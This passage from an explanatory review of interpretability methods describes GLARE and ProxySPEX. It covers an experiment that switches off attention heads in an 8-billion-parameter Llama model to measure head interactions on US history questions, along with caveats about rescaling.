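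*GLARE* (2026) lets users ask questions about an existing image classifier in ordinary language. It builds on a method that describes each class by a logical formula over objects, such as "bed and lamp, or bed and curtain" for a bedroom (an invented example). Such a formula can represent overlapping pairs, which ASTRID's groupings can't. But an "and" in the formula doesn't prove that the log-odds are non-additive, as the earlier example of two illness markers showed.

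### Parts of the network as attributes

A network also has the same internal parts for every input. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. These heads pass information between the words of a text, and the model has 32 of them in each of its 32 layers. The researchers analysed three layers at a time, which gave 96 heads and 4,560 possible pairs.

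In one experiment, researchers switched off random selections of a model's attention heads and recorded how many of 120 multiple-choice questions on US history it still answered correctly. Like ASTRID, this method measures interactions over a dataset, here the set of questions, and uses the correct answers. The experiment used 5,000 selections and took about two and a half hours on one processor, with no retraining.

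The researchers then used the results to decide which heads to keep. On the other 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen by summing single effects or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections. This suggests that the interactions help predict which heads the model can do without. But a single question changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and the test covers only one school subject.

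Butler and colleagues also found that interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Their procedure may have created some of this interaction. After switching off some heads, they scaled up the combined output of the rest to compensate, so removing one head changed the contribution of every other head in its layer. This would create interactions even if the heads' effects were otherwise additive. The rescaling does not obviously explain why the interactions grew with depth, since they rescaled every layer in the same way.
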